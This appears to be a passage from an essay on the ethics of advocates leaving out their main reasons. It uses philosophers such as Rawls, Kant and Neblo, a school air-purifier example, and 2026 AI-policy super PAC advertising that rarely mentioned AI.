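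The legal philosopher Martin Golding argued that a decision is justified if the reasoning is good, whatever the judge privately believes. Schwartzman answers that people are more likely to give good reasons when they believe them. People also can't correct a reason they don't know about. If the visitor's real reason is to prepare for a pandemic and he doesn't say so, nobody on the school board will know to ask whether this model cleans the air fast enough to matter in one, or whether a stock of masks would be a better purchase. The board then loses a chance to improve the protection he cares about most.

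Since outsiders can't see motives, some philosophers prefer a standard that people can check. Chrisman, in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, separates sincerity from discursive integrity, which means taking responsibility for a claim by backing it up or modifying it when others disagree. By this standard, an advocate who promised care homes fewer infections should have changed the promise once the English trial found no clear reduction, and anyone can check whether he did. But an advocate could defend the sick-day figures well for years without revealing why he cared about clean air, so discursive integrity doesn't settle whether leaving out his main reason was honest.

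In *Motive Matters*, a 2014 draft paper, the political scientist Michael Neblo argues that motives matter in public debate. One of his examples is a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people, and who borrows a respectable argument that others hold sincerely. Neblo also cites research suggesting that politicians often choose a policy first and then use polls to find the rationale that sells it best. He reasons that if nearly every position has some respectable argument for it, requiring people to give one doesn't restrain anybody.

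AI campaigners use polls in the way Neblo criticises when they decide they want inspections of powerful models and then test whether jobs or children make the better message. Their fear of extinction is nothing like racial dislike, and they can sincerely care about jobs as well, but Neblo's point is still useful because motives help to predict what people will do next. A superintendent who knows why the visitor came can guess that he will return next year to ask about ultraviolet lamps.

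### Arguing from premises you don't share

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that citizens deciding fundamental political questions should offer each other reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies could accept. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he also allowed what he called reasoning from conjecture, in which a speaker starts from what he believes to be another person's basic doctrine and tries to show that it supports a conclusion they can share. For instance, an atheist could tell a believer that religious toleration is a limit God sets on human liberty. The atheist is claiming only that the believer has grounds of her own for toleration, not that God exists.

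Rawls required that the argument be "sincere and not manipulative", and that speakers openly explain their intentions and state that they don't assert the premises. *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour* (Wong, 2018) quotes this condition in full. Wong's example is a speech that Senator Bernie Sanders, a secular Jew, gave in 2015 to about 12,000 people at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Sanders quoted Matthew and Amos against economic inequality, and told the audience that he was neither a theologian nor an expert on the Bible. He changed few minds, but some students said they appreciated his sincerity. Schwartzman has also defended the method against the charge of insincerity.

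Co-benefit framing usually involves less pretence than this. Kaufman thinks that colds are bad and that clean air would prevent some of them, so he believes his own argument when he talks about absences. Rawls's condition matters more when an advocate appeals to a worry he doesn't share. Environmental harm came top in the British trial of messages about AI. A campaigner who privately thinks data centres use a trivial amount of water could still campaign on water, but Rawls's condition would require him to tell people that he isn't worried about it himself, and few campaigns would survive that admission.

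Rawls's rules apply only to judges, officials, candidates and campaign managers when they discuss constitutional matters and basic justice. Churches, universities and other associations can argue as they like. Rawls also rejected the demand that people always state their deepest reasons. On his view, an advocate who cares about people living thousands of years from now can keep that private and argue from the lives of people alive today, as Shulman and Thornley recommend.

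Rawls lets people leave religious and philosophical doctrines out of political arguments because others can reasonably reject them. This permission doesn't extend to hiding the risk of a pandemic, because the chance that somebody will release an engineered virus is a factual matter that a school board of any faith can weigh.

In *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, a reply to Wong, David Stevens and Matthew Clayton agree that anyone who conceals beliefs or intentions is arguing in bad faith. But they say an honest outsider can still look biased, arrogant or insincere. Admitting that he doesn't share the listener's belief may make things worse, because she may wonder what he really thinks of it. Stevens and Clayton would rather leave the persuading to people who already share most of the listener's faith.

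The equivalent for clean air would be to send a school nurse who really does care most about coughs. She would be sincere and would look it. But if a biosecurity fund picked her because school boards trust nurses, and paid her to travel from district to district, the fund would be leaving out its main reason even though she was giving hers. The fund could easily fix this by letting her say who pays her.

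### Whether the listener would still agree

Immanuel Kant proposed a publicity test for actions that affect other people's rights. An action is wrong if its maxim, the principle the person acts on, could not be made public without defeating itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, passing the test doesn't prove an action right, and the test applies to the maxim, not to the person's actual motives. "Talk to schools about what schools care about" passes easily, and Kaufman has published an essay recommending it. "Don't tell schools what you are after, because they would refuse" fails because it would stop working as soon as schools read it.

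A stricter test for co-benefit framing is whether this particular listener would still agree after learning the main reason. Four superintendents who have just signed orders for air purifiers might react differently to learning that the visitor's main reason was pandemic protection. One might not mind, and another might keep the order but wish she had known earlier. A third might cancel because she now suspects that the visitor was careless with the attendance figures. The fourth might cancel because parents in her district still argue about COVID-19 and she doesn't want a pandemic group in her schools.

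The third superintendent has good grounds, since an advocate's main reason can affect how he reads the evidence. The fourth does too. The quarrel has nothing to do with whether the filters work, but managing quarrels with parents is part of her job, and she would be the one answering their emails. The visitor may think she is being silly, but an advocate who decides for himself which objections are reasonable will tend to dismiss the inconvenient ones.

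The philosopher David Luban, quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, thought the best way to get officials to make policies that could withstand publicity was to make publicity more likely. The visitor's problem is similar. If he is confident that the superintendent would still say yes, he risks almost nothing by telling her his main reason. If he expects that telling her would lose him the order, he knows he is relying on her ignorance.

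### Kaufman's essay and a senator's bill

Kaufman easily passes these tests. He tells readers that he comes to clean air "from a biosecurity angle" and adds that the health and economic benefits are substantial too. He gives a reason he considers good, names the one that matters most to him, and leaves readers to choose between them. The example's only weakness is that most of the essay's readers were probably interested in biosecurity already. A salesman who turned the essay into a leaflet for schools could drop the mention of biosecurity without making anything in the leaflet false.

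Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, is a harder case. Brad Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs it. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. That same week, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, the group launched its first advertisement, in Tennessee. It promoted Senator Marsha Blackburn for her Kids Online Safety Act and her proposal for a national AI law.

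Protecting children is one of the group's stated aims, so it may be a real reason and not just a useful one. The group also sent candidates a questionnaire that covered children, national security, whistleblowers and the balance between state and federal power. Its co-founder Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, lists protecting children first among the causes that he says aren't partisan, in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Schwartzman's rule suggests testing how much the children's bill mattered by asking whether the group would still have paid to praise Blackburn if she had written the same bill but opposed every AI safeguard. If not, the bill was a reason for viewers to like her but not enough of a reason for the group to support her.

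The audience also gives something different in return. A superintendent who buys a purifier isn't also supporting the visitor's other plans. Viewers who come to like a senator because of children's safety strengthen her on every subject she votes on. Those subjects included an AI bill meant to put into law President Trump's call for a national framework, which came from an order aimed at state AI laws. Public First Action lists preserving the states' authority over AI among its priorities. A parent in Tennessee would have needed to know both facts to work out what the group wanted from the senator.

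The source of the money matters too. A viewer might reasonably want to know that a company selling AI has paid a group to campaign for rules on AI, whether she thinks the company is acting on principle or wants rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Anthropic announced its gift, so reporters could tell her about it, but Public First Action doesn't have to name its other donors. A spokesman told CNBC (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026) that the group may use Anthropic's money only to educate the public about AI policy, not for political purposes.

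### Election advertisements that left out AI

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US federal elections as long as they work independently of the candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future, whose main funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, wants one light national set of rules. Three committees linked to Public First Action want stricter safeguards. By mid-July, Leading the Future's network had spent $23.5 million on congressional races and Public First's had spent $16.6 million, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its sister non-profit planned to spend a total of $140 million on the midterms.

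Most of the advertisements didn't mention AI. In Texas, a Leading the Future committee called American Mission spent about $372,000 on a spot that promoted Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". It came closest to the subject when it cited his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Public First's side did much the same. A committee backed by Anthropic spent more than $950,000 on Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman in Utah, and the advertisement shown there relied on Trump's praise for her. Wieder reports in *'I got crushed'* that both networks have largely avoided the subject of AI.

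The Texas Tribune looked at what candidates with support from the networks said about AI on their own websites.

| Texas candidate | Network | Spending by March 2026 | AI on the candidate's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Steinmann, Republican | Leading the Future | About $511,000 | Cut regulation to stay ahead of China |
| Jace Yarbrough, Republican | Leading the Future | Almost $130,000 | Beat China in AI investment |
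| Carlos De La Cruz, Republican | Public First | Almost $480,000 | Tighter controls on chip exports, better security at AI laboratories |
| Colin Allred, Democrat | Public First | Close to $150,000 | A federal framework that leaves state rules in place |

The groups' leaders have talked more about their goals than about why the advertisements omit them. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said its money would build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). Josh Vlasto, who helps lead the group, told CNBC that it was urgent to set national rules while the technology was young. Carson promised that no official who backed safeguards would stand alone. Public First said it supported Maloy because she had worked on AI regulation and shown leadership with other Republicans, and neither point appeared in the line from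 Trump.

Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas, explains the method better than the groups do. He told the Tribune that the committees aim to "elect kindred spirits". They help candidates who already agree with them win, so they don't need to change anyone's mind about AI. On this view, the advertisements are meant to help the candidate, so they focus on whatever wins votes in that district. A voter who wants a Trump conservative gets one, just as a superintendent who wants fewer absences gets a filter.

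The comparison fails because the voter also gets everything else the candidate stands for. Under Schwartzman's rule, the test is whether American Mission itself believes that being a Trump conservative is reason enough to support Gober. It evidently doesn't, since the same network has also backed Democrats, so in effect it offered viewers a reason it wouldn't have acted on itself. Rawls held candidates' campaigns responsible for what they say on a candidate's behalf, and a super PAC, though legally separate from the campaign, speaks for the candidate too.

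Leading the Future would have more trouble than Public First if voters were asked whether they would still agree once they knew its main reason. Polls show that most voters are sceptical of AI and don't want data centres near them, so some Texans might have thought again on learning who paid for the Gober spot. Many of the same voters would probably have liked Public First's candidates more if they had known why it chose them. By staying silent, Public First therefore hides less that voters would object to, but it also misses a chance to show that people will vote for safeguards, which Carson says he wants to prove.

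Leading the Future reported in May that its own polling found 52% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one. If the group trusted that result, it had little reason to hide the subject. Both networks may have stayed silent about AI because it still ranked low among voters' concerns, and a campaign with thirty seconds on television will use them to talk about Trump, jobs or drug prices.

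The committees did talk about AI in one expensive race. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Each network spent more than $7.5 million on the race. Public First's side praised him for writing the law. Leading the Future's side argued in an early attack that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, which was an honest statement of the group's position.

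Another advertisement attacked Bores for a different reason, his link to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, whose committee had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022. The sponsor, Leading the Future, used it to ask whether that was really who should be shaping "AI safety for our kids". But Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger safety law than the one New York finally passed. The link was real, so the advertisement may not have contained a false statement. It still invited parents who wanted more protection to vote against a man whom the sponsor opposed for seeking too much of it. A clean-air advocate's stated and unstated reasons support the same policy, but this advertisement appealed to a concern that was a reason to support Bores.

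People who want stricter rules also leave things out. Americans for Responsible Innovation did not mention the draft bill's safety provisions in its advertisements against Lori Trahan. Its objections to preemption were sincere, but a viewer who feared an AI catastrophe would have wanted to know about the safety provisions too.

### When people find out

Bankman-Fried's money had already caused trouble for one candidate. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a newcomer who had worked on AI policy and pandemic preparedness, ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional district in Oregon. Bankman-Fried's committee, Protect Our Future, spent more than $10 million on the race, an unusually large sum for a first-time candidate in a House primary. The committee said it wanted to elect people who would prevent pandemics, but its ads relied heavily on Flynn's life story, including a childhood in poverty.

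Rivals and reporters asked why a cryptocurrency billionaire cared about a seat in Oregon, and many suspected he wanted friendly rules for his industry. Flynn came second with about 18% of the vote, half the winner's share. The committee had never kept its interest in pandemics secret, but many voters first heard of it when people questioned the billionaire's motives. They might have been more likely to believe it if the advertisements had begun with it.

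Flynn's defeat is weak evidence about the effect of leaving out a main reason. Voters may have resented the amount of money or tired of seeing him every evening. He had also spent years away from the state, and his main opponent was an experienced legislator with strong local support. A campaign that talked about pandemics from the start might have lost by more.

The 2026 primaries don't show that groups lose votes by staying silent about their main reason. By the end of June, Leading the Future had backed 26 candidates in completed primaries, and 25 of them had won. Every candidate Public First supported had also won, except Bores. But both groups pick their races carefully, so they would have had good records anyway. The results also don't measure trust, because voters who never learned who paid for an ad had no chance to feel deceived by it.

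When opponents learned who was paying, they quickly came up with their own explanations. Phil Lyman, who ran against Maloy in Utah, said he wasn't against AI or data centres and suspected that the money had more to do with old-fashioned politics. Stewart, the co-founder of Public First, held Maloy's seat before her, and Lyman wondered whether Stewart was still controlling it. The group may have chosen Maloy purely for her work on AI, but it hadn't said so in its advertising, so voters had little to weigh against a suspicion of patronage.

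The harm from discovery can fall on people who had no part in the omission. Suppose a clean-air group could sign up 50 school districts by being open about pandemics and 60 by keeping quiet, with a one in five chance that a newspaper exposes the omission and half of the 60 cancel. Keeping quiet still looks better, since the group would keep 54 districts on average. But if the story also led 40 districts to cancel with other clean-air groups, the expected total would fall to 46, fewer than the 50 from being open. The group wouldn't bear those extra losses. Bores was in a similar position to the other groups in 2026, when his opponents used another man's fraud against him.

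### The defence that politics works this way

Other groups used these methods before the committees did. Fairshake, a committee funded by cryptocurrency companies, put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, and its advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. Congress later passed a major law that the industry wanted. OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, counted more than $1 billion of spending that year from sources that don't disclose their donors. After years of this, voters may assume that any glossy advertisement has a hidden purpose, just as customers assume a shop wants their money.

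The defence also has a philosophical version. Neblo discusses the political theorist Judith Shklar, who counted hypocrisy as one of the few vices that strengthen liberal democracy. If people have to argue in terms that others can accept, even a disreputable person may end up making a respectable argument. An AI investor who can win only by supporting candidates with popular policies on drug prices has at least helped to elect people with those policies. Neblo's reply applies here with some force, because a committee that can choose any popular subject in any district isn't restrained by having to choose one.

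The groups' aims are also public. Leading the Future publishes its opposition to rules that it thinks stifle innovation, Public First Action lists its priorities on its website, and both speak freely to reporters. A Texan who noticed the name American Mission at the end of the Gober ad could have traced it to Leading the Future in a few minutes. But almost nobody does this for a thirty-second ad, and viewers can't tell from names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC that there is anything to look up.

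Voters also seldom see an argument about AI together with the names of the donors behind it, even with disclosure rules. Super PACs have to report their donors, but most of their advertisements don't mention AI. Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, was set up to argue openly for the industry's policies, but as a non-profit it doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

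"Everybody does it" is a better defence for a cryptocurrency company than for someone who warns of catastrophe. The company wants a particular law, and once the law passes, it doesn't much need the public to believe anything else it says. Advocates who fear an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover need people to trust their judgement about events that have never happened, with no record to check it against. Soares thinks understating a danger makes listeners doubt it. Hiding a main reason may do more damage, because a listener who finds out will wonder what else the advocate left out.

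Disclosing the main reason is easier when offering air purifiers to schools than when campaigning in elections. A political committee that named AI in every advertisement would probably lose some votes. An advocate offering purifiers only has to add a sentence to the leaflet saying that his group works on school air mainly because it fears a far worse pandemic. The superintendent can then ask him about it before she signs.
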